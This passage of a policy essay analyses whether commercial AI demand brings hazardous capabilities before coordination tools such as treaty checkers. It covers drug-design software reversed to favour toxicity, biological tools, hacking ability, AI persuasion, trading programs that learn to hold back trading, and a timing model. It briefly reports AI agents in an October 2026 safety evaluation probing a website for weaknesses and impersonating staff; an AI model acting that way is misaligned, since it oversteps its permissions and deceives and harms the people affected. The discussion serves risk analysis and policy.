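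The same influence can be seen within a single model, Ripple. Ricursive calls it general-purpose, and keeps a private version for its chip-design platform. The company added extra computer code to the training data and focused on coding when it tested changes to the design. It reports a score of 80.5 on a coding benchmark, just above the 80.1 it gives for Beam, an American model nearly eight times as large. The peace charity in the example could have Ripple for free, but Ricursive shaped the model for engineers.

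How much the choice of training tasks matters depends on how far skills carry over from one task to another. Suppose a year of commercial training raises a model's coding score by 20 points, and a quarter of that gain carries over to mediation. The mediation score rises by 5 points without anybody paying for it, but the gap between the two scores widens by 15. If nine tenths carried over, the gap would widen by only 2 points, and the choice of training tasks would hardly matter. Researchers can easily measure the gain in coding, but without a good test of mediation they can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

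## From commercial tools to hazards

Some commercial AI systems would take far more work than others to misuse for large-scale harm.

A commercial system can contribute to harm in four ways:

1. Somebody reverses its goal, so that a program built to avoid poisons looks for them.
2. Somebody uses the same skill on another target, such as a stranger's network instead of their own.
3. The system makes some other dangerous technology cheaper or quicker to develop.
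4. The system fails, or does something nobody intended, when so many people depend on it that the damage spreads.

### Reversing a drug-design program

Drug companies want software that predicts whether a molecule is poisonous, because finding out late in development is expensive. In 2020 a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to talk about misuse of this kind of software. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues took the company's own program and made it reward predicted toxicity instead of penalising it. Within hours it had proposed 40,000 molecules, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). These included a known nerve agent and new molecules that the program rated as more toxic. The team made none of them and published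 the result as a warning.

The experiment showed how easily somebody could redirect the program, but not that the new molecules were toxic, a distinction that *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* draws. It is still a clear example of commercial demand producing a capability close to a hazardous one, because the company already had nearly everything the experiment needed.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, doubted that the result meant much in practice. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, she said past programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not work. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had its own factory and trained chemists, yet the nerve agent it released on the Tokyo underground in 1995 was impure and killed far fewer people than it might have.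 A list of new molecules would not have helped the cult, which struggled to make and deliver a poison that chemists had known about for decades.

Those later steps may become easier. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the treaty that bans these weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its scientific advisers concluded that AI could reduce the expertise and time needed to design toxic chemicals. They also looked at laboratories where machines run experiments on instructions that customers send over the internet. These are still mostly found in advanced research, but companies have begun to sell access. Inspectors who watch for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment would see only part of such a customer's work, so the advisers suggested that providers check who their users are.

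### How many biological tools are risky

Biological tools have a worse worst case than chemical ones because a contagious disease can spread around the world, while a poison harms only the people exposed to it. The same capability is often useful for both medicine and misuse. For example, *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* notes that a model that designs antibodies against flu could also help someone make a virus more dangerous.

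The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading biological AI tools. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning each should get a closer look. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives matching figures: 23 per cent of the leading tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5 per cent of those, or eight of the 13, were fully open source.

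Few developers have added safeguards to their biological AI models. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, mostly released since September 2024. Only 3.2 per cent had any documented safeguard, or 1.4 per cent excluding the leading language models. An AI system extracted most of this information from papers. People checked every safeguard it reported, but for most models they did not check whether it had missed any, so the true share could be somewhat higher. Many of the models pose little danger and may not need safeguards.

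Preventing misuse of these tools is harder than preventing misuse of a chatbot, which can recognise and refuse a dangerous request. A protein model receives a string of letters and returns a prediction, with no information about what the user wants it for. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that safety therefore depends mainly on controls outside the model, such as deciding who gets access. Some developers leave data on dangerous viruses out of the training, but if they publish the model, somebody else can train it further on that data.

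Epoch's survey also complicates the claim that commercial demand creates the hazard. Nearly half of the models were for protein engineering or small-molecule design, the two skills drug companies most want. But universities built most of the models surveyed, although companies were more prominent among the best-known ones and Epoch could see little of what drug companies build for themselves. A company such as Isomorphic Labs keeps its best system secret to protect its profits, which also keeps it away from most people who might misuse it. A university laboratory that wants other scientists to use and cite its work has good reason to publish everything.

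### Novices in a laboratory

Language models might help with a different part of the problem, by teaching unskilled people to do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers worked on tasks that resemble the steps needed to produce a virus, using a harmless one. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading language models, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

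Of the 77 people with AI help, 4 (5.2 per cent) completed the three main tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference is too small to show that AI help had any effect. People in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

AI may still have helped people in the trial. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks and usually got further before failing. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had expected about 19 per cent of the internet-only group to finish. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

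Hong and colleagues tested language models from mid-2025, not design tools like the one Urbina's team repurposed. Those tools have mostly helped people who already know some biology. General-purpose agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, may now be changing that. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that coding agents can run specialised biological software from a researcher's plain-language instructions. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats the combination of agents and biological tools as a separate risk. An agent could let people use the software without understanding it, but someone would still have to handle the cells in the lab.

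### Paying to find holes in software

A company that finds a hole in its software before a thief does can save a lot of money. Suppose a bank has a 4 per cent chance each year of a break-in that would cost it $50 million. Its expected loss is $2 million a year, so a tool that halves the risk is worth up to $1 million a year.

Companies already pay people to find security flaws in their products. Google gave outside researchers nearly $12 million in 2024 for reporting flaws, and in 2025 Apple raised its top reward to $2 million. Attackers also pay for flaws. Crowdfense, a broker whose customers are governments, offered up to $7 million in 2024 for a working way to break into an iPhone. Finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the buyer plans to repair it or exploit it.

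Much of the demand comes from businesses that pay for models to write and repair code rather than for security work, but a model that can repair a program can often find ways to break it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that the best ones completed about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 it also tested the first model that could complete a task meant for experts with ten years' experience. Models have improved considerably since then. The tests were set exercises, though, and a real company may notice an intruder and respond.

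Whether such a tool favours the defender depends on who uses it first and how often. Suppose a new program has 20 flaws and the tool has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one every time it runs. If the developer runs it once before release, about two flaws remain, and an attacker who then runs the same tool has an 85 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the developer runs it three times, the attacker's chance drops to about 2 per cent. (This assumes that the tool misses flaws at random. If it always misses the same ones, the attacker finds nothing either way.)

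Software already in use is more of a problem, because customers have to install the patches. In 2017 thieves stole the personal data of about 147 million people from the credit-reporting company Equifax. They got in through a flaw that the software's developers had fixed two months earlier, but Equifax hadn't installed the patch.

Security products can also cause harm by failing. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The damage was large because so many organisations had bought the same product.

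### Predicting clicks and changing beliefs

Meta's advertising system often makes money by finding people who already want to buy shoes, which doesn't require changing anyone's mind. Political manipulation, by contrast, requires the ability to make people believe things they didn't believe before.

In one study, language models were superhuman at persuasion by text, as measured by how far they shifted people's agreement with a policy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people discussed a British policy question by text with either an AI model or a human persuader. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated. The AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did,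 even though they had chosen the topics, prepared in advance and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000.

The AI systems' advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much they write. After being coached and allowed to study the AI's methods, the debaters still trailed it by about 4 points, but they matched it when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Those limits cut the number of checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The total number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were poor at telling which claims were false.

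The AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers. When people could give part of a £1 payment to Save the Children, the fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

However, the effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's average effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. The conversations also typically lasted about ten minutes or more with paid participants, and a campaign can't easily get that much attention from voters.

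Hackenburg and colleagues used general-purpose models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, so advertisers' demand for better click prediction did not produce this skill. Advertising companies know a lot about individuals, but it is unclear how much that helps. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes one study that found messages tailored to a person's psychology worked much better and another that found only small gains.

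An advertising system could add reach. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that for mass persuasion, the number of people who see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. A propagandist could use an advertising platform to find receptive people and a language model to argue with them.

### Trading programs that learn to hold back

Trading programs can hurt other investors without anyone planning it. Suppose two traders know that a share selling at $100 is worth $112, and each share they buy raises the price that both of them pay by 5 cents. If they compete, each buys 80 shares, the price rises to $108 and each makes $320. If each buys only 60, the price rises only to $106 and each makes $360. But either one could then cheat by buying 90 and make $405, so holding back should be unstable unless the other trader can punish cheating.

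Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that simulated trading programs trained by reinforcement learning came to trade cautiously, even though they had no way to communicate. In some conditions, they learned to trade cautiously until an unusual price suggested that another program was trading aggressively, and then to trade aggressively themselves for a while. In others, they stopped trading aggressively after a few unlucky losses and never learned that it would have been profitable. Because they all made the same mistake, they all earned more than they would have by competing.

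Prices then reflect less of what the traders know, and other investors do worse. In the example, the price ends $6 below the share's real value instead of $4.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and these programs have none. That is a good reason to choose another word, and it matters in court because competition law usually requires proof of an agreement, but it makes no difference to the investor who gets a worse price. A more serious objection is that real markets may not behave like the simulation, since trading firms use far more complicated programs and compete with many different kinds of trader.

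We have better evidence of sudden failures. On 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and then recovered almost as fast. US regulators found that an automated program had been selling a very large number of futures contracts into a volatile market, and that high-speed traders had briefly passed them back and forth. In 2012, faulty software lost the trading firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes. If many firms train similar models on the same data, their models may also sell at the same moment. Much of this damage, unlike a death, can be reversed, because exchanges can stop trading and sometimes cancel trades.

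### Cheaper chips

A better chip layout is harmless by itself, but it contributes to hazards by making computing cheaper for everyone who trains or runs AI. If a new design cuts the cost of each calculation by 10 per cent, a $100 million budget buys about 11 per cent more computing, whether the buyer is developing a vaccine, a hacking tool or a tool for checking treaty compliance.

Cheaper computing would do more for general-purpose models, including their ability to hack, persuade and operate other software, than for specialised design tools. Epoch AI thinks that the amount and quality of data limit biological models more than computing does. Even the largest training runs for models built only for biology use about a hundredth of the computing used for the leading general-purpose models, and Urbina's team needed only an ordinary desktop computer.

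Ricursive Intelligence plans to have AI design better chips, which would then be used to train better AI. This would strengthen the link. It could speed up hazardous and protective uses together, which Bostrom would count as neutral for security, but it could leave people less time to prepare.

### Which markets are closest

The table ranks the markets by how little work remains between the product and serious harm, starting with the closest.

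| Market | Main route to harm | What still stands in the way | Protective products from the same demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software security | The same skill used on another target | Patches, and defenders who respond | Patches and systems that detect intruders |
| Drug and protein design | A reversed goal, or the same skill used on another target | Making, testing and delivering the agent | Vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostic tests |
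| Trading | Failure at scale | Trading halts and limits on each firm's risk | Software that detects market manipulation |
| Advertising | Click prediction used to find people to manipulate | Limited attention, and effects that fade | Detection of fake accounts and clicks |
| Chip design | Cheaper computing for other technologies | Nearly all the work of building those technologies | Security features inside chips |

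Software security comes first because an attack is software that someone can use without a laboratory. A ranking by the worst possible outcome would put biology first, since an engineered pandemic could kill far more people than most computer attacks. The order of the lower three is less certain, and a much faster cycle of chip design and AI training would move chips up.

The third step of the original argument, that profitable systems are closer to serious hazards than neglected ones, therefore looks strong for software security and drug design. A mediation program could help companies fix prices, but it would be little help in making a pathogen. The argument is weaker for click prediction and chip design, because most of the danger comes from other systems that they help.

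Protective products often use the same technology as the hazardous ones but have different users. The OPCW's advisers think that software that predicts toxicity could help the organisation recognise new chemical threats, including substances not on the treaty's lists. Controls on biological tools also have to protect medical research. In August 2026 RAND proposed nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). One was to protect the tools and data behind recent medical advances. RAND also argued that good preparation for outbreaks could deter an attacker.

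But companies develop protection commercially only where somebody will buy it. A company can sell a flu vaccine every winter, but a vaccine against a disease that nobody has caught yet has few possible customers apart from governments. Similarly, a bank will pay to repair its own programs, but those programs often include free code that volunteers maintain. If an AI tool finds a hundred flaws in that code, the volunteers may not have the time or money to fix them.

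## Which capability arrives first

Mediators can't pay to build a language model, but they may be able to pay to adapt one, and adapting one gets cheaper as models improve. A coordination tool that nobody can afford to build today may become affordable in a few years without any new buyers. In that case weak demand delays the tool instead of preventing it, and the order of arrival depends on the length of the delay.

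### A simple timing model

The following model is an invented illustration and not a forecast. Let V be what a system would be worth to everyone who benefits from it, and let a be the share of that value its builder can collect. A company builds the system as soon as aV exceeds the cost. If the cost is C today and falls each year by a factor f, the company builds after

t = ln(C / aV) / ln(f)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each system has a revenue-to-cost ratio, aV/C. If the gap is the more profitable system's ratio divided by the less profitable one's, then

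delay = ln(gap) / ln(f)

Suppose a drug-design system and a treaty-checking system would each be worth $2 billion and cost $5 billion to build today. The builder of the drug-design system can collect half of its value, or $1 billion, while the builder of the treaty checker can collect only 0.5 per cent, or $10 million. Assume each system is built once its cost falls to the amount its builder can collect. If costs fall fivefold a year, the drug-design system arrives after 1.0 year and the treaty checker after 3.9 years, a delay of 2.9 years. If costs fall tenfold a year, they arrive after 0.7 and 2.7 years, a delay of 2.0 years.

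Raising the reward for the treaty checker tenfold, to $100 million, would make the checker arrive 1.4 years sooner if costs fall fivefold a year, or 1.0 year sooner if they fall tenfold. Another tenfold rise, to $1 billion, would bring it forward by the same amount again.

Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the gap, a large error in estimating the gap has a much smaller effect on the delay. If the gap were 1,000 instead of 100, the delay at the faster rate would be three years instead of two. Differences in cost count as much as differences in revenue, so if the treaty checker cost only $50 million today, the two systems would arrive together despite the gap in revenue.

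### How fast prices fall

The fivefold and tenfold rates come from *The Price of Progress* (2025), in which Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues measured how quickly a given level of performance gets cheaper. For dates between April 2024 and November 2025, they multiplied the number of tokens each model used to complete a test by the lowest price on the market, then compared the models that offered the best value at the time.

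On a test of advanced science questions, the price of achieving a given score fell 5.3-fold a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 2.4 to 11.5. For a 100-fold gap, that interval implies a delay of 1.9 to 5.1 years. The price fell 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics and 4.7-fold a year on software repair. The software repair estimate rests on only 13 data points, and its interval runs from 0.7 to 32. A factor below 1 means a price increase, so prices may have risen.

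Other researchers get quite different rates:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | Delay with a gap of 100 | Time gained from a tenfold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu: price per token at a given capability, across models on sale | 1.7-fold | 9.0 years | 4.5 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues: better algorithms only | 3-fold | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues: science questions | 5.3-fold | 2.8 years | 1.4 years |
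| Gundlach and colleagues: mathematics | 11.7-fold | 1.9 years | 0.9 years |
| Roodman and Bye: five tests of maths, science and games | 13-fold | 1.8 years | 0.9 years |

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated the slowest fall, about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. One reason is that Zhu looked at the whole range of models on sale, while Gundlach and colleagues looked at the best value. A builder with a tight budget will usually pick the cheapest model that can do the job, so the faster rates seem more relevant. But Zhu also found signs that six of the benchmarks used for the capability scale had leaked into training data, which can make newer, cheaper models look better than they are. Without those six, the estimated fall was much slower in some versions of the analysis. Other estimates that rely on public benchmarks could have the same problem.

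At the other extreme, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold each year. Scoring 75 per cent on the science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and the cost had fallen to 0.04 cents within 18 months. The fall is steepest just after a model first reaches a given level, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. A hundredfold cost gap would close in about 13 months at the first rate and three years at the second. A coordination tool that relies on a new ability may therefore catch up quickly, while one that relies on an older, cheaper ability has less to gain from waiting.

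Prices also fall in steps. Half of the total decline in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025, because cheap new models came out in those months. From January to July 2026, the index didn't fall. If one new model cut the cost of both systems from $5 billion to $5 million, they would become worth building on the same day, even if their revenues were very different. If prices instead stopped falling for a long time after only one system had become worth building, the delay before the other did would be longer.

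### Running a model and building a system

These figures are only a stand-in for f, because they measure the price of running a model, not the cost of building a system with it. The two are connected, since developers run models many times while building and testing a product. But Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that running costs recur with every use, whereas a developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers. The price studies leave out this training cost, which is harder to cover when a system has few users.

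The cost of training may fall faster still. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, examines how quickly better methods let developers match an existing level of capability. The rate in the title would shorten the delay to 1.1 years. A commenter on the post calculated that the cost falls 16- to 26-fold a year for some levels of capability, and thought this estimate was reasonable or slightly high.

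Prices can also fall for reasons other than better technology. Gundlach and colleagues attribute part of the decline to competition. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they used models that anyone can run, which leave little room for a markup, and divided out the falling price of hardware. The remaining fall was about threefold each year. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, added that investors have let AI companies sell at a loss. If the subsidies stopped, f would be smaller than recent prices suggest.

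A good test score also does not guarantee a working product. Epoch AI's *Publications* page describes a November 2026 trial in which six models, including the two that led its capability index, attempted real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Another commenter on Roodman and Bye's article argued that real work costs more than the model's answer, because it also includes paying for retries, checking software and a person to sign off the result. The commenter expected the total cost to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. Zhu found no established decline in the price per completed task, but had token counts from only one period, summer 2026, and for few of the cheapest models, so the question remains open.

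All these studies hold performance fixed. Gundlach and colleagues report that the price of running the best available model on the same tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models are bigger and reason at greater length. If a government can hide treaty violations with the latest model, inspectors may need the latest model to find them, and waiting won't make their job cheaper.

The model also assumes that f is the same for both systems. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect AI to do more and more of the research, so that progress in each field will depend increasingly on where companies and governments spend their computing power. If they spend it where the revenue is, costs will fall faster there. If the drug-design system's cost in the example falls tenfold a year and the treaty checker's falls fivefold, they arrive after 0.7 and 3.9 years, and the delay between them grows from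 2.0 years to 3.2.

### Costs that computing doesn't reduce

Some costs hardly fall, and they can matter more than f. Suppose $9 million of the treaty checker's cost is for engineers with security clearances, access to secret footage and independent inspection of the code. Its builder can collect $10 million, so only $1 million is left for computing. If the cost of computing falls tenfold each year, the builder must wait 3.7 years instead of 2.7 for it to fall far enough. If the fixed costs were $11 million, nobody would build the system however cheap computing became. The same $9 million would make no noticeable difference to a drug-design system that earns $1 billion.

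Secret data and treaty talks are reasons to doubt that coordination tools will merely arrive late. A government won't hand over footage of its reactors just because graphics processors have become cheaper. Rival governments may also take years to trust a program and agree on the rule it should check. AI might shorten the talks by drafting and comparing proposals, but ministers still have to decide what they can accept.

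Clinical trials are also slow, and they delay protection against a hazard more than the hazard itself. A program that predicts how molecules behave is ready as soon as somebody trains it, while a vaccine or antiviral drug designed with that program needs years of testing in people. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects physical research to advance proportionally less than digital research by 2030, although it also expects strong incentives to clear the bottlenecks. Slow physical work also holds back anyone who has to make a weapon in a laboratory, but not someone attacking computers.

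### From a tool to its effects

A hazardous capability usually does little harm until someone misuses it, and a coordination tool has little effect until rivals adopt it, so the date that matters to most people comes some time after the capability is built.

If the drug-design system arrives after 0.7 years and a capable misuser appears six years later, the harm comes after 6.7 years. If the treaty checker arrives after 2.7 years and rivals adopt it three years later, it begins to help after 5.7 years, before the harm, even though it arrived second. If the misuser needs only four months, the harm comes first by more than four years. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that open models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by about four months in May 2026, which is a reason to take the shorter wait seriously.

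Misuse has an advantage over treaty-making because one misuser can be enough to cause harm, while a treaty needs all its main parties. Suppose 100 groups could misuse a tool, and each has a 1 per cent chance of trying in a given year. The chance that at least one tries is about 63 per cent. Suppose also that five governments each have an even chance of adopting a tool for checking treaty compliance that year. The chance that all five do is about 3 per cent. Both calculations assume that the decisions are independent. In practice, governments often follow one another, which raises the chance that all five adopt the tool, and most would-be attackers would fail, which makes harm less likely than an attempt.

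An AI agent may cause harm without anyone misusing it, so the harm could come almost as soon as the agent exists. Epoch AI reported that in October 2026, during an outside company's safety evaluation, agents looked for weaknesses in Epoch's website and impersonated its staff. The agents didn't reach any private data.

In a podcast interview about the paper, Vaintrob repeatedly named adoption as her main worry about coordination and forecasting tools. She also thought adoption could increase fairly quickly once people saw others using early versions. Some of those early users are businesses such as supermarkets, whose experience may not reassure a foreign ministry.

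### Would a deliberate speed-up last?

If weak demand only delays a coordination tool, someone could shorten the delay by paying for it directly. Forethought's appendices to the paper by Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt discuss several reasons the effect might fade.

Companies may already have taken the best opportunities, which leaves a charity little to speed up. Even where it finds an opening, its money may drive away private investors. Suppose a charity puts $5 million into a negotiation tool, and investors who had planned to spend $4 million on something similar decide the field is too crowded. Total spending rises by only $1 million, and progress gradually returns towards its old path unless the charity keeps paying. Forethought replies that investors may take a year or two to react, and that a charity can choose tools that investors would have ignored anyway. This reply is stronger for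 treaty verification, which attracts hardly any private money, than for contract negotiation.

A second worry is that AI will soon make the work trivial to repeat. Vaintrob's interviewer compared it to designing a special computer for scientists when ordinary computers would be fast enough in five years. The methods could also go out of date, as those of older translation programs did when deep learning arrived. Vaintrob accepted that a new general model might erase a specialised tool's lead, but argued that the tool could still be very valuable in the months before the model came out. She cited a study by Epoch AI in which improvements made after training, such as better prompts and fine-tuning, raised performance as much as using 5 to 30 times more computing in training would. If the computing needed for a given result falls tenfold a year, such improvements give a lead of roughly 8 to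 18 months.

In the timing model, one would expect the effect to fade. The tool was going to arrive anyway, so speeding it up by a year gives people one extra year of use, and the value depends on what they do in that year. They could sign a treaty that remains in force, or collect data that improves the next tool. If nobody uses the tool before the market would have supplied it, the money achieves almost nothing.

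Forethought therefore favours short-term projects, because it is easier to predict which methods will still be in use next year than in five years. It also prefers good datasets to software written around one model, since a new model can usually learn from the same data. Work that needs human participants or slow biological experiments is another candidate, because AI will take longer to make it cheap. A collection of practice negotiations by experienced diplomats, for example, would be a dataset that needs human participants to produce.

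Speeding up a protective tool could also speed up the hazards. A successful negotiation tool might attract more investment to AI in general, though it might also draw skilled people away from building more powerful models. Forethought thinks both effects would be very small for tools like this, which are peripheral to AI research. It is less confident about automated research, where progress in one area can spill over into others.

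### Does a year or two matter?

Redwood Research has measured AI progress by the longest task that AI has an even chance of completing at a fraction of a person's cost, from a quarter down to a thirty-second. If that length doubled every three months, a one-hour limit today would grow to 16 hours in a year and 256 hours, more than six working weeks, in two years. A treaty checker that arrives two years after a hacking system could therefore face a far more capable opponent than its designers had in mind.

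The hazard also spreads during the gap. At Roodman and Bye's average rate, a task that costs $1 million to do with AI today would cost about $6,000 in two years. If open models stay four months behind, anyone could download a model with the capability for the last 20 of those 24 months.

On the other hand, politics may be too slow for the gap to matter. The 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground tests. A treaty that covered them came only in 1996, and it is still not in force. If two countries need ten years to negotiate a limit on AI, getting the verification software two years sooner may change nothing, unless the lack of it is holding up the talks. The gap may also be short compared with the period of danger. If a hazard lasts for 20 years and is equally likely to strike in any year, a tool that comes two years late misses a tenth of the risk. That share rises to half if half of the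 risk falls in the first two years, when nobody has prepared.

How much a gap matters therefore depends on the hazard. A gap of a few months is serious in software security, where an attacker can use a new tool on the day it appears and a defender can respond within weeks. It matters less for a weapon that takes years to make or a treaty that takes years to negotiate. It would matter most if AI progressed so fast that governments had only a year or two in which a treaty could still slow it. In that case, a delay of 2.9 years would have the same result as never building the tool.

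### Dates that would show the order

People who disagree about the order often compare different stages, such as a laboratory demonstration of a hazard with the everyday use of a coordination tool. A fair comparison needs dates for the same stage on both sides:

| Stage | Hazard-adjacent capability | Coordination-relevant capability |
|---|---|---|
| It works | Independent testers report that a system completes a dangerous task as well as experts | A system beats experienced mediators or inspectors on a published measure |
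| People can get it | A free or cheap version does the same | Both sides of a dispute can inspect it and use it |
| It changes events | Investigators confirm that an attack depended on it | Rivals sign or enforce an agreement that depends on it |

In the first row, hacking is ahead of mediation, since a model had completed an expert-level hacking task by 2025, while the best-known AI mediator had outperformed only amateur mediators. The order is less clear in biology, because nobody has shown in a laboratory that the molecules from the best-known misuse experiment are as toxic as the program predicted.

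A complete set of dates would not show that demand caused the order, because the hazardous task might be easier. Pairs of tools that use nearly the same skill for different customers would be better evidence. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the US State Department gave its staff an internal chatbot in 2024, between one and two years later. That lag is within the timing model's range, but security reviews could explain it as well as a small market could. Comparing when shops got video software to look for thieves with when inspectors got it to look for missing nuclear fuel would help separate these two explanations.

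The US-China dialogue on AI could be another test. If the two governments fund verification and a working system follows within a year or so, the main obstacle was probably the lack of a buyer. If they fund it for several years and still have no system that both trust, the obstacle was probably the data, the politics or the difficulty of the task.

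## What public funding could change

In the timing model, a tenfold larger reward brings a treaty checker forward by about a year, but only if a lack of money is holding the project back. The project may instead lack a buyer, training data or a way to measure success. Governments can supply any of these, and economists have studied several ways to do so, mostly in medicine, energy and defence.

The general case for public research money is strong. Bryan and Williams, in *Innovation*, explain that the first inventor bears the cost of a discovery, others build on it without paying, and nobody can fully insure against failure. Markets can also fund too much research, as when companies race for the same prize, but on balance, one estimate they cite puts society's return on company research at no less than twice the companies' own return. That estimate is an average across many industries, so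 a government can't determine from it whether a particular treaty tool is worth buying.

*Push funding*, such as a grant, is money a funder pays for research before there is any result. *Pull funding*, such as a prize or a guaranteed purchase, is money a funder promises for a result. If the project fails, the funder bears the loss under push funding, and the developer bears it under pull funding.

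### Grants

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for 28 per cent of American medical research in 2008. Comparing well-funded fields with poorly funded ones isn't enough to show what such money achieves, because officials may favour fields where discoveries are already likely. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) solved this problem in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* by using NIH's method of awarding grants. Each NIH institute ranks applications by reviewers' scores and funds them in order until the money runs out. Applications just above the cut-off are about as good as those just below, so a field's success in winning grants near the cut-off is partly luck.

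Suppose eight applications from one field fall near the cut-off, and four are expected to win grants. If six win, the field receives a windfall of two grants, or about $3.2 million at the average grant size. Azoulay and colleagues calculated such windfalls for 14,085 combinations of disease, scientific field and year, then counted the company patents that drew on NIH-funded research or on similar work.

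An extra $10 million from NIH led to about 2.7 more company patents. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0 to 5.4, but a simpler comparison that didn't rely on windfall funding gave 3.6. Few of the patents covered anything close to becoming a medicine. By the same method, it took about $130 million to produce one extra patent on a drug in late-stage trials or beyond.

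Half of the patents that resulted from NIH grants were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for. A grant for AI that verifies treaties might likewise do more for shop security than for treaty inspectors. NIH could rely on drug companies to turn its discoveries into products, but treaty verification has no such industry, so a grant would fund the research and someone would still have to buy the resulting system.

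Grants can also help companies directly. Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) compared small companies that narrowly won or lost energy research grants from the US Department of Energy. The first award, usually about $150,000, roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital. An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), reports a rise from 10 to 19 per cent. According to the National Academies, the award also raised patenting, weighted by citations, by at least 30 per cent.

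The second award, about $1 million, did much less. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, in which Howell summarises her research, reports no measurable effect apart from a small rise in patenting. Nearly 40 per cent of first-round winners didn't apply for the second round, and those with venture capital were especially likely not to. The rules seem to have put them off, since a company could not change its business strategy or be more than half owned by investors.

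Howell thinks the small grants worked because they paid for prototypes. A company could also build a prototype treaty checker on a small grant, but would have few investors to show it to.

The source of research money can also affect who can use the results. Howell and four co-authors found that university researchers published less when their federal funding fell, but were twice as likely to become inventors on a patent. This was partly because they turned to private funders, who often claim the results. This matters for verification tools because rival governments need to inspect them, and a public funder can require publication.

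A grant can pay for data or a way to measure progress instead of the system itself. For AlphaFold, the Protein Data Bank supplied the data and the CASP contest supplied the measure, and their funders didn't have to know which laboratory would succeed.

### Buying new technology

A public agency that orders new technology is a buyer as well as a funder, and it must decide how precisely to describe what it wants. The US Air Force tried two approaches to this at the same time, and *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compares them.

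In the Air Force's conventional competitions for small companies, officials specified the product they wanted in detail, in one case an affordable, durable, electrically conductive replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018, it also held open competitions, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. Howell and colleagues studied 2,283 companies that had never won such an award, again comparing those just above and just below the cut-off.

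Winning an open award raised a company's chance of a later military contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points, compared with an average of about 17 per cent. It also raised the chance of attracting venture capital by 12 points and of obtaining a patent by 8.9 points. Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, but they made a company more likely to win another award from the same programme. This suggests that some companies were relying on small grants without producing anything the Air Force later bought.

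Open competitions attracted younger companies, but this doesn't explain the whole difference in results. Companies that had applied to the conventional programme also did better after winning an open award, and conventional awards produced more patenting when the topic was less specific. Howell and colleagues think open competitions let companies offer technology that officials didn't know about, often by adapting something they were already building for private customers.

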